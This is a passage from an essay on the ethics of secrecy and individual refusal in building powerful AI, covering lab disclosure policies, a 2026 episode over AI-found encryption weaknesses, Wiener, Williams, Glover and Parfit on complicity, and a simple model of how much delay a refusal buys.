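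Alexander acknowledges that this argument assumes a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from far below human intelligence to far above it very quickly. It also assumes that such an AI would be difficult to control. He agrees that if AI improves slowly and does what its users want, it matters who owns it and openness makes more sense. Even in that case, he is not very worried about monopoly, because rivals overtook Microsoft and governments know how to regulate companies.

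Critics of secrecy reject one or both assumptions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has argued that the real catastrophe would be for a few companies to control AI. The story about the bomb also exaggerates how much a recipe would help its readers. Anybody can find car parts, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of expensive chips, so the recipe would mainly help rival companies and governments. Alexander's bomb is more like a finished model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are free to download, because running such a model costs far less than training one.

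On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, discussed the essay in an email to Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman. He accepted that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI released the emails in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its mission.

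The company's motives were therefore mixed both while it shared its methods and after it stopped. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that the earlier policy of sharing had simply been wrong. OpenAI has since released the weights of some models for anyone to download, but not those of its most capable models, and it still doesn't publish full details of how it makes them.

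The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, went further in November 2018. Nate Soares announced that it would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually to make AI safer. The institute was studying how thinking machines could work in theory, and feared that its findings might help people build unsafe ones. Soares also hoped that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. Two years later, the institute reported that the research had gone more slowly than it had hoped. If the ideas were leading nowhere, keeping them secret didn't protect anyone, and outside readers might have pointed out the problem sooner. The institute now mostly argues in public for an international halt, and its 2025 draft treaty would restrict research into better ways of building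 AI.

Anthropic took a middle position in a March 2023 essay on its views about safety. It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, but would publish safety research. It also promised to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. It still keeps its training recipe private, but now demonstrates a great deal, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

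None of these organisations has shown that its secrecy worked, because nobody can observe what readers would have done with the unpublished papers.

### Merton's norm

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite ideal in 1942. He argued that scientists expect each other to treat findings as the product of collaboration, so findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. He called secrecy the antithesis of this norm. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who left much of his best work unpublished. Merton thought people might admire Cavendish's modesty, but that it was misplaced from the point of view of science as an institution.

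Merton's norm is awkward for AI companies, because they owe a good deal to other people's openness. Nearly all language models descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A company that builds on such work and then publishes nothing uses shared knowledge without adding to it. Still, Merton was describing what scientists expect of one another, and a profession can make exceptions to its norms. Whether it should make one here depends on what openness achieves.

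Openness lets outsiders find mistakes. If something in a company's training method makes its agents likely to cheat, researchers who can't see the method can study the cheating but not its cause. Openness also helps people defend themselves, since they can't prepare for a machine they know nothing about. And it stops a few people from having too much power. A company with the only creative machine would choose which diseases to work on, and could sell its discoveries at whatever price it liked.

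In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom agreed that openness does good in the short and medium term by spreading useful technology faster, but he had doubts about the last stage of a race to build a very powerful machine. A company twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, for example, has time for the nine months of safety tests it needs. If publishing its methods has cut that lead to two months, it must either skip most of the tests or let the rival finish first. In an earlier model of such races by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, danger also rises when the teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to neglect safety.

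Bostrom's answer was for a company to share safety techniques and let outsiders inspect its goals and plans, but not explain how to make a more capable machine. This would make it easier to watch how power is used, but it would not achieve Altman's 2015 aim of taking power away from those who have it. Bostrom's example also assumes that the leading company would spend its extra time on safety, but a company with no close rival might just take longer to sell the same machine.

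At a conference in Prague in 2018, an audience member asked five panellists what a scientist should do after discovering how to build an "evil" AGI. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* reports their answers. Hava Siegelmann, of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said to publish at once, because she thought that no technology is evil and that others might find good uses for it. The questioner then explained that the machine could never do any good, and Irakli Beridze of the United Nations and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge said not to publish the research. The writer Alexey Turchin would give it only to trusted people, as one might give a grenade to a trained soldier but not to a child. The investor Tak Lo offered to buy it, probably as a joke.

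The clarification made the question much easier, because there is no case for sharing something if no good can come of it. Siegelmann answered a more realistic question, since the discoverer of a general method can't know that nobody will find a good use for it. But good uses aren't enough to support her answer, because harmful uses may come sooner or do more damage than the good ones can repair.

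### The attack and defence test

In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose assessing the disclosure of research by asking whether it would help people who want to do harm more than it would help those trying to stop them. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they would have learned it anyway, whether they can use it to find a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard that remedy would be to put in place everywhere.

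Computer security experts have argued about this for decades, and many of them favour disclosure. Somebody who finds a bug in a web browser usually tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. The repair may be a few lines of code, and millions of computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way. If a program writes convincing lies, for example, nobody can send out an update that stops readers from believing them.

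Researchers can also choose how much to release. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, lists the options in order: the idea alone, an outline in code, a detailed paper, the trained model, the source code, and a product that anyone can use. The reader needs less skill at each step. He expected the number of people able to misuse AI to keep growing, because ready-made tools were replacing expertise. He also noticed that some companies withheld their strongest systems while free websites offered much the same services. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, such a company gives up the benefits of publishing without depriving attackers of much.

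After OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, Gabrielle Samuel's *Is openness in AI research always the answer?* (2019) mentioned the possibility of holding back code until other researchers had built a tool to counter it. The delay would give defenders a head start, as it does for the browser maker. But it works only if the danger is specific enough for somebody to build a counter-tool, and the makers of a machine that invents new kinds of attack can't say in advance what the tool would have to stop.

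Defenders can use a creative machine without knowing how to build one, so selling access gives them much of the benefit of publishing the method, while the company can still turn attackers away. This is probably the strongest argument for withholding the method, but it depends on how the company behaves. If the company raises its prices, shuts down or refuses access to people it dislikes, defenders have no alternative. Being able to use the machine also doesn't help researchers who can't judge whether it is safe without seeing how it was trained.

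### The weaknesses in encryption

In late 2026, AI companies had to decide how much to disclose about the codes that protect the internet. Many people confused two sets of findings. Anthropic published the first set, which was theoretical. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret the second set, which affects encryption already in use.

Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but can't feasibly recover them from the product. A powerful quantum computer could solve that problem. Nobody has such a computer yet, but engineers have begun replacing older systems with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

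The published findings concerned this newer mathematics. Anthropic showed them to outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, and released them on 30 November. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum method that, in theory, solves some of the problems behind two of the new standards faster than earlier methods. For the key sizes in use, it is much slower than existing methods. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the company's reasons for publishing, which are close to Merton's. The company wanted others to test the work, find its limits and use it to design stronger standards.

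During the two weeks in between, rumours spread that AI had broken the internet's encryption. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) could not see why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumours began, given that it posed no immediate threat. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said the people who kept the secret had caused unnecessary panic. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Mallory Knodel (2026) defended the delay and thought the commentators should have waited. She is right that somebody had to check whether the result was dangerous, and two weeks isn't long for that. But Aaronson's complaint is about the end of the period, when the experts were presumably fairly sure the result was harmless and the public still wasn't sure.

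The second set of findings is more serious. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards.

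The companies have a good case for keeping the method secret under Shevlane and Dafoe's test. Organisations can already protect themselves by moving to the new standards, and to do that they need to know which old systems to replace, but not how to break them. The move is slow, however. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own in the first half of 2027, and many organisations have fewer engineers and older equipment. If the companies published the method now, attackers could use it long before most defenders had finished.

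The comparison with the lock leaves out the cryptographers, who want to know whether the same idea could weaken other systems. For now, they have to rely on the companies' assurance that the new standards are safe from it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the outside experts who assessed the published papers, urged AI companies to share even their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort the companies spent on each. Defenders could then judge which systems to trust, while attackers would learn relatively little.

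The case for not naming the affected systems is much weaker. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Neither it nor the other agencies involved said which systems the discoveries affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Christopher Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to work it out. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the problem might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. By 3 December, according to Mowshowitz, Google and Mozilla had announced that they were moving away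 from P-256.

A capable attacker could follow all this as easily as Valsorda did. An ordinary company's computer department probably couldn't, so by then the silence was mostly keeping information from defenders. Soghoian feared that they would panic and rush to replace their systems without enough planning or testing, which costs more and can shut down important services. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances* reports a sensible rule from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He prefers open publication, but if a discovery is too dangerous for that, he thinks researchers should at least name the affected algorithms and explain how serious the problem is. Bostrom had noticed in 2011 that partial information is sometimes dangerous, and that the remedy may then be to provide more.

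Eurasia Review compares the affair with an asteroid that astronomers discovered at the end of 2024. The European Space Agency published updated estimates of the chance of an impact in 2032, which fell from 2.8 percent on 18 February 2025 to 0.001 percent a week later. The author wants similar short, dated statements about cryptography that separate what experts know from what they must keep confidential. That seems reasonable, though the astronomers had an easier job because publishing the odds could not make an impact more likely.

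### Whether to slow the research itself

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that only small teams working closely with the agency were to continue the work. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause, and both appear to be continuing the research.

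Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing discovery. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If honest researchers stop trying, the weaknesses remain, and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on her authority.

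Whether a pause helps depends on how attackers would otherwise learn of the weaknesses. If they would soon find them on their own, a pause only delays defenders. But research also produces results that can be stolen. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an article reposted on LessWrong, reports that some intelligence officials fear China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Keeping the results secret would not stop a thief who gets into the building, but a pause would mean there were no new results to steal.

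Some evidence supports Goldwasser's side. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that anyone with a good enough model could find them. But these companies have some of the best models, so we can't infer from their success how soon a weaker laboratory would follow. A pause would be a mistake if the others are three months behind. If they are two years behind, most organisations could replace their old systems before anyone else found the weaknesses, provided that the two companies protected their work from theft.

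The NSA's motives are also unclear. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and was using them to read other people's messages. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. But an agency that breaks codes may have reasons to discourage such research that have little to do with protecting the public.

### Teaching, answering questions and demonstrating

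If a builder has a duty not to publish her method, she also has a duty not to teach it to a class, since the students could write it down and post it. But much of what might help somebody build the machine falls outside this duty. Every AI engineer needs linear algebra, for example, but a professor who refused to teach it would hinder thousands of harmless students without slowing a dangerous one, who could learn it from a textbook. A course should be judged by how much it adds to what its students could already do. If it supplies the one step that nobody outside a few companies knows, teaching that step is close to publishing it.

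Defenders also need to be taught how attacks work. Cryptography courses show students how to break codes, because someone who has never broken a code is unlikely to design a good one. A rule against teaching anything an attacker could use would gradually leave a country without people able to protect it. Turchin's trained soldier is perhaps the best model. A teacher can choose her students, so she can first find out what they want the knowledge for and ask them to keep the details to themselves.

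Answering questions is harder, because a refusal to answer can reveal the secret. Readers of Aaronson's blog asked him whether AI companies were hiding a breakthrough. He said he had heard about one. When critics called him an irresponsible rumour-monger, he replied that in 21 years of blogging he had always answered questions as honestly as he could, and that he had refused to lie. Because he always answered, his readers could have inferred nearly as much from silence as from a yes. Someone who expects to keep secrets has to start declining such questions while she still has nothing to hide, so that a later refusal doesn't give her away.

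Small disclosures can reveal more than people intend. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed on its unpublished paper, wanted to be able to prove later that he had known about it. He posted a hash of the title, a string of characters calculated from the text. A hash can't be turned back into the text, but anyone can check a guess by calculating its hash and comparing the two. Michael DeBono had two AI models generate plausible titles until one matched. The announcement of the Cryptography Incident Review Group also revealed more than intended. Experts had formed the group to calm people down, but Knodel observes that people took its existence as a sign of catastrophe.

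Demonstrating a machine without explaining it is the mildest kind of disclosure, but Bostrom's example of the nuclear bomb shows that it can help rivals. A rival who sees that something works no longer has to fear spending years on an impossible project, and may find it easier to raise money. Readers of Leonardo's note would still have learned that somebody had found a way to stay under water for a long time. This is why Anthropic promised in 2023 to be careful about demonstrations as well as papers.

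Much of that effect comes from the first demonstration. Once several companies had shown that machines could make important discoveries in mathematics, their rivals learned little from one more theorem. They learn more from a demonstration in a new field. When the governments and companies confirmed in December that AI had found real weaknesses in encryption, they gave every hostile laboratory a reason to look for them. They also gave every bank and hospital a reason to replace its old systems, which those organisations probably wouldn't have hurried to do otherwise. The warning was worth giving only if most defenders can replace their systems before attackers find the weaknesses.

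## Whether one person's refusal makes a difference

If one person refuses to build a creative machine or share the method, someone else may soon build it or publish the method anyway. Norbert Wiener gave two seemingly contradictory answers to this problem in 1947.

### Wiener's two answers

A Boeing engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the US government during the war. Wiener refused in a letter that *The Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He accepted that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki he no longer thought this was necessarily innocent. He believed that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He also thought that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power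 to the people they trusted least.

Wiener didn't claim that his refusal would stop the missile. The government owned the paper and could supply it, and he admitted that the engineer could get it with enough effort, so he could protest only "pro forma". He was glad the paper was hard to find because this gave him a chance to raise the moral issue. He also promised not to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so they could decide for themselves. The promise and the publicity were more likely to change something than the refusal, because the government couldn't supply ideas he hadn't yet written down, and any scientist he persuaded would refuse missile work.

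*The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) is an extract from the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener says that he and his colleagues had helped to start a science with great possibilities for good and evil, and that they could not suppress it. If they tried, they would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought the best they could do was to help a large public understand the work, and to keep their own research in fields far from war, such as physiology. He had already tried to warn American trade unions about automatic factories. One or two senior union officials listened sympathetically but thought the unions were not prepared for such large questions.

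In *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, Triclot calls Wiener's position very difficult, if not contradictory. In Triclot's account, Wiener first thought he could destroy his work or keep it to himself. He then decided it was better to publicize the invention as widely as possible, because others would soon reach the same results without sharing his concern about the consequences.

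The two answers conflict less than they seem to. In the letter, Wiener refused to help one user with a weapon in which he saw no good, while the book was about a whole science, much of it useful. He also kept refusing in his own work. Triclot reports that he left computer science, where most of the money came from military or related agencies, and worked on intelligent artificial limbs for disabled people. Since he didn't expect this to hold back computers, he must have had another reason.

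The letter soon attracted critics. Fenwick (1947) praised Wiener as honest and courageous in *Pure Science*, a two-part article in the American Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*. But in the second part, he called the refusal "of limited utility" and wrote that people with lower moral standards but more consistent logic had already attacked it successfully. He asked whether Wiener would have to suppress all new findings, since nobody can tell which ones an army might use later. He also thought it unfair to blame the generals, because scientists had told them about nuclear fission. He argued that research had become collective. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war, and only governments and big businesses could pay for work on that scale. Fenwick concluded that one scientist's refusal was a "brave but utopian gesture", and that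 only socialism could change what science was for.

If research is collective, one scientist is easy to replace. But a collective project also needs many people, so it is more vulnerable if many of them refuse together. Fenwick's argument is therefore a stronger case against refusing alone than against refusal in general.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave a shorter version of the same argument when he left Google in 2023. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. According to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The word "excuse" suggests that he didn't find the argument entirely convincing.

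### The replaceability argument

Written out in full, the replaceability argument goes like this:

1. If I don't build the machine, somebody else will.
2. Their machine will arrive as soon as mine would have, and will do at least as much harm.
3. Building the machine is wrong only if it leaves the world worse off than refusing would.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to build it.

People who argue that one person's refusal makes no difference usually defend only the claim that somebody else will build the machine. That isn't enough, because if the other person would take five years longer, there would be five more years to prepare defenses, and if the other person is more careful, the machine may do less harm. A builder can also accept every fact in the argument and still deny that only the result matters.

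A more ambitious version of the argument is that a careful person has a duty to go first because the other builder would be worse. Amodei argues this way when he says he wants to keep authoritarian states from building such machines first. This argument needs more evidence than Hinton's excuse does, because it depends on comparing two machines, at least one of which doesn't exist yet.

The argument also reduces the credit a builder can claim. If a rival would have found the same cure six months later, the builder has saved only the patients who would have died in those six months. She can't count all the lives the cure saves and then dismiss the harm on the ground that somebody else would have caused it.

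### George and the weapons laboratory

The British philosopher Bernard Williams tested this reasoning on an invented case in *Against Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate, can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that the post will otherwise go to someone without scruples who would probably push the research harder.

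Utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, seems to imply that George should take the job. His family would be better off, and so would anybody the weapons might be used on. Utilitarians who dislike this conclusion often look for a less obvious harm that would change it, but Williams doubts they can find one here. George may feel terrible if he accepts. But if he feels terrible only because he thinks he has done wrong, and by utilitarian standards he hasn't, then a utilitarian can't consistently give that feeling much weight. His example is also unlikely to influence anyone, because he isn't a public figure and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about such work.

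The Oxford philosopher Jonathan Glover took less obvious effects more seriously. *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist in almost the same position. Glover pointed out that if the excuse works for this scientist, it also works for a hired killer or a concentration camp guard, because someone will always take those jobs. But he believed that the consequences of an act decide whether it is right, so he couldn't reject the excuse just because it has unpleasant implications.

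Glover thinks it doesn't help to ask the scientist, as many people would, what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question has to describe the scientist's situation fully, including the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if the scientist refused. The answer is then the same as if we had asked what difference one person makes. Other philosophers have proposed versions that leave out some facts about what others will do, but Glover thinks these can lead to disaster. For example, a country that disarmed on the assumption that every other country would too might be destroyed.

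His warning is reasonable, but he overlooks the effect of people refusing together. Each of ten biologists may be right that one of the other nine would take the job, but if all ten refused, the laboratory would have nobody. They therefore have a reason to talk to one another before any of them accepts.

Glover thinks the best reply lies in the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for something more useful to do, whereas the person who takes his place might not have done anything useful otherwise. An AI researcher who turns down a job building more capable machines could work on ways to detect their misuse. Refusing on principle may also make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job but secretly works as slowly as possible has to lie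 all day, and Glover thinks he may find it hard to keep the lying out of the rest of his life.

Some of these effects can reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. When people lose confidence in a currency, they stop buying it, which makes others lose confidence too. A spiral can also help a small political party grow, because each good result persuades more voters that it might win. One refusal could start a spiral if it makes the next refusal easier. Glover admits that nobody can usually say where a spiral begins or how fast it will move, so refusing in the hope of starting one is a gamble.

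He also admits that side effects may favour taking the job if the scientist has no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, which is roughly George's situation. A famous AI researcher's situation is different, because newspapers report her resignation and other companies want to hire her. The people whose refusals would have the most influence often have the least to lose by refusing.

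### Harm that many people do together

Sometimes a person makes a difference that is too small to notice. Glover imagines a village where 100 people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The following week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he hasn't noticeably harmed anyone, but the villagers still have no lunch.

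Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could detect that share. Each bandit took one-hundredth of each of 100 lunches, so he is responsible for the loss of one lunch, the same as the week before. An AI company that makes a dangerous technology slightly easier to build can't excuse itself by saying that each improvement is tiny.

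In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a crueller version of Glover's beans example. A thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned a dial a thousand times, and although no single turn made a noticeable difference, the victim ended in agony. Now each torturer turns each of the thousand victims' dials once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

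This also covers cases in which one act really makes no difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each can say the man would have died anyway, but if neither had fired, he would have lived. Together they killed him, and it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

What this implies is less clear for a builder whose rival has not yet built anything. The second gunman has fired, whereas the rival may never build. But by the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had creative machines, so none of them was a lone builder with a rival in waiting. Each could say that such machines would exist without it, but they couldn't say with the same confidence that the machines would exist without all three. If their machines do serious harm, Parfit's principle would let us hold all three responsible. It doesn't tell one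 company what to do if the others have refused its request to stop.

Fairness might give that company a reason to hold back if most of the others already have. Glover thinks failing to do one's share is unfair when it makes things harder for other people, as when someone stops helping to push a car up a hill. Staying at home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) points out that a person who cares about fairness may think it wrong to take advantage of others even when it leaves them no worse off. If nine companies gave up a profitable machine for safety and a tenth built it, the nine would have a complaint on either view, because the tenth would make their sacrifice pointless.

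### Complicity and integrity

Suppose a builder's refusal would have no good effects. The machine would arrive on the same day and be just as dangerous, and nobody would hear that she had refused. She might still not want to be the person who built it. The law often takes a similar view of responsibility. A court would convict a getaway driver even if the gang had a second driver ready, because he helped with the robbery that took place.

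Williams defended this kind of reason in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. He argues that people build their lives around certain commitments, such as George's opposition to chemical weapons. A utilitarian has to treat that opposition as one source of satisfaction among many, and tell George to give it up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. If a colleague is willing to do terrible research, George must do it himself to keep the colleague out. Williams thinks this cuts George off from his own actions, and calls it "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

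Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs other considerations. His other example is Jim, a traveller in South America who finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. Their captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks that utilitarianism is wrong about George but probably right that Jim should shoot. One difference he mentions is that the people at risk are in front of Jim, whereas the victims of George's weapons are hypothetical or in the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* warns against treating the two stories as simple counterexamples to utilitarianism. On its reading, Williams mainly objects to how utilitarians reach their answers, whether or not the answers are correct.

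Williams's appeal to integrity gives a builder little practical guidance. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) notes that Williams says nothing constructive about how George and Jim should decide, except that they should consult their commitments. Utilitarians reply that people should also ask whether their commitments are worth having. An engineer may be as committed to building a creative machine as George is to opposing chemical weapons, and integrity alone can't show which of them is right.

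Glover is harsher. He discusses the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thinks that someone who lives by this principle keeps his own hands clean while other people suffer for it. He compares this with a story in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her only good deed was to give a beggar an onion, so an angel holds out the onion to pull her from the lake. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

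Glover doesn't think that people who refuse are usually so selfish. He admires Solzhenitsyn, and points out that we can admire someone's character without agreeing with everything it leads him to do. He also thinks the good effects of Solzhenitsyn's stand were well worth the risk, and writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". So even a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, has reason to want some people to refuse without calculating the effects.

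Integrity is a good reason for refusing when refusing does little harm to other people. If the machine will arrive anyway and be just as dangerous, the builder's refusal harms nobody, and she is entitled to spend her life on something else. The reason is weaker if her place would go to someone much more careless, because then strangers would bear an extra risk so that she could avoid taking part. In either case, she can't claim to have protected the public unless she has some evidence that her refusal delayed the machine or made it safer.

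### How often others make the same discovery

How long a refusal delays a machine depends partly on how often people independently make the same discovery, which is called multiple discovery. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in the paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and four astronomers discovered sunspots around 1611. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients and enough able people, somebody will combine the ingredients.

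Robert Merton, the sociologist who described scientists' duty to share their findings, argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. He thought many of these had only one discoverer because other scientists working toward the same result stopped when they saw it in print. Of the 264 multiple discoveries he had studied with Elinor Barber, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 multiple discoveries with about 30 other scientists. On Merton's view, other scientists could have made Kelvin's discoveries without him, but it would have taken many of them to do so.

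Lists like these leave out everything that only one person discovered, so they don't show that most discoveries are inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated the problem in 1963 by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. By chance, about 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, which is very close to Merton and Barber's figures. But about 368 apples will have only one hand on them, and another 368 will have none. So there could be hundreds of multiple discoveries even if most discoveries were made by only one person and many possible ones were never made.

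The effect of one person's refusal also depends on how long the second discoverer takes. Two of Henry Cavendish's unpublished results show how much this can vary. In the early 1770s he showed that the force between electric charges weakens with the square of the distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, about 12 years later. In 1781 Cavendish also found the relation between voltage and current that we now call Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827. Cavendish could hardly have known in advance which result would take longer to rediscover.

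The history of neural networks gives Hinton's excuse some support. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a famous paper on backpropagation, the method engineers use to work out how each number in a network should change to reduce its errors. Paul Werbos had described such a method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Parker and Yann LeCun had arrived at similar ones by 1985, so others clearly would have invented backpropagation without Hinton. But hardly anyone took up Werbos's version, so it is less certain that someone else would have made the method popular or kept working on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest.

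Recent gaps have been much shorter, as with the weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic found separately. One would expect this when a few companies hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use similar machines. Price's model assumes that researchers choose discoveries to pursue at random, but AI companies can tell which ones would be most valuable and are all pursuing them.

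### How long one refusal delays the machine

A simple model shows how the number of rivals affects the delay. Suppose that only one builder knows the method, and that each of her rivals would take 20 years on average to find it. The rivals work independently, and each one's chance of success is the same every year. If she refuses to build the machine, the average delay is 20 years with one rival and 20/n years with n rivals, because the machine can be built as soon as any of them finds the method. That is 2 years with ten rivals and 6 months with forty.

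Suppose also that her machine would carry a 5 percent risk of disaster, and that a rival's would carry 8 percent if the rival built it today. If the rival's risk never changes, refusing is a mistake on these figures, however long the delay, because it replaces a 5 percent risk with an 8 percent one. Refusing lowers the risk only if the rival's risk falls below 5 percent during the delay. If everyone's safety methods improve so that the risk falls by a tenth each year, as in some of Bostrom's calculations, this takes about four and a half years.

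She can't decide whether to refuse from the average delay alone, because a rival may succeed early by luck, while the risk is still high. Averaged over all possible delays, the risk from the rival's machine is 8 percent × n/(n + 2.1), where 2.1 comes from the rate at which safety improves.

| Number of rivals | Average delay | Chance that a rival succeeds within a year | Average risk from the rival's machine |
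|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 5% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 10 years | 10% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 14% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 5 years | 18% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 2 years | 39% | 6.6% |
| 40 | 6 months | 86% | 7.6% |

So if she cares only about the risk of disaster, she should refuse if she has up to three rivals and build if she has four or more. With four rivals, the average delay is five years, longer than the four and a half she needs, but the early successes still push the average risk above 5 percent.

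The model makes the large assumption that once she has built her machine, nobody else builds one. The AI companies haven't behaved that way. If her ten rivals build theirs anyway, her machine raises the total risk from 6.6 percent to about 11 percent, and refusing is clearly safer. To justify building, she would have to show that her machine would stop her rivals or make theirs much safer. Amodei's "race to the top" is supposed to make rivals' machines safer.

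The rivals may not be independent either. If all ten depend on the same missing idea or the same supplier of chips, they may succeed or fail together, and the delay could be closer to 20 years than to two. But a rival's chances usually improve from year to year as computers get cheaper and published research accumulates, so a method that would take 20 years to find at today's pace may take less. A company that already has a machine for making discoveries could also use it to look for the method.

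The figures for risk are just as uncertain. Most builders probably think they are more careful than their rivals, and they can't all be right. Fairly slight overconfidence could reverse the decision. If the risk from the machine in the example is really 7 percent, refusing to build it becomes the safer choice with up to 14 rivals. The model also leaves out the people who would die waiting for the machine's cures, which counts against refusing, and what the builder would do with her time if she refused. If she spent it on safety research that her rivals adopted, she might lower their risk by more than the delay does.

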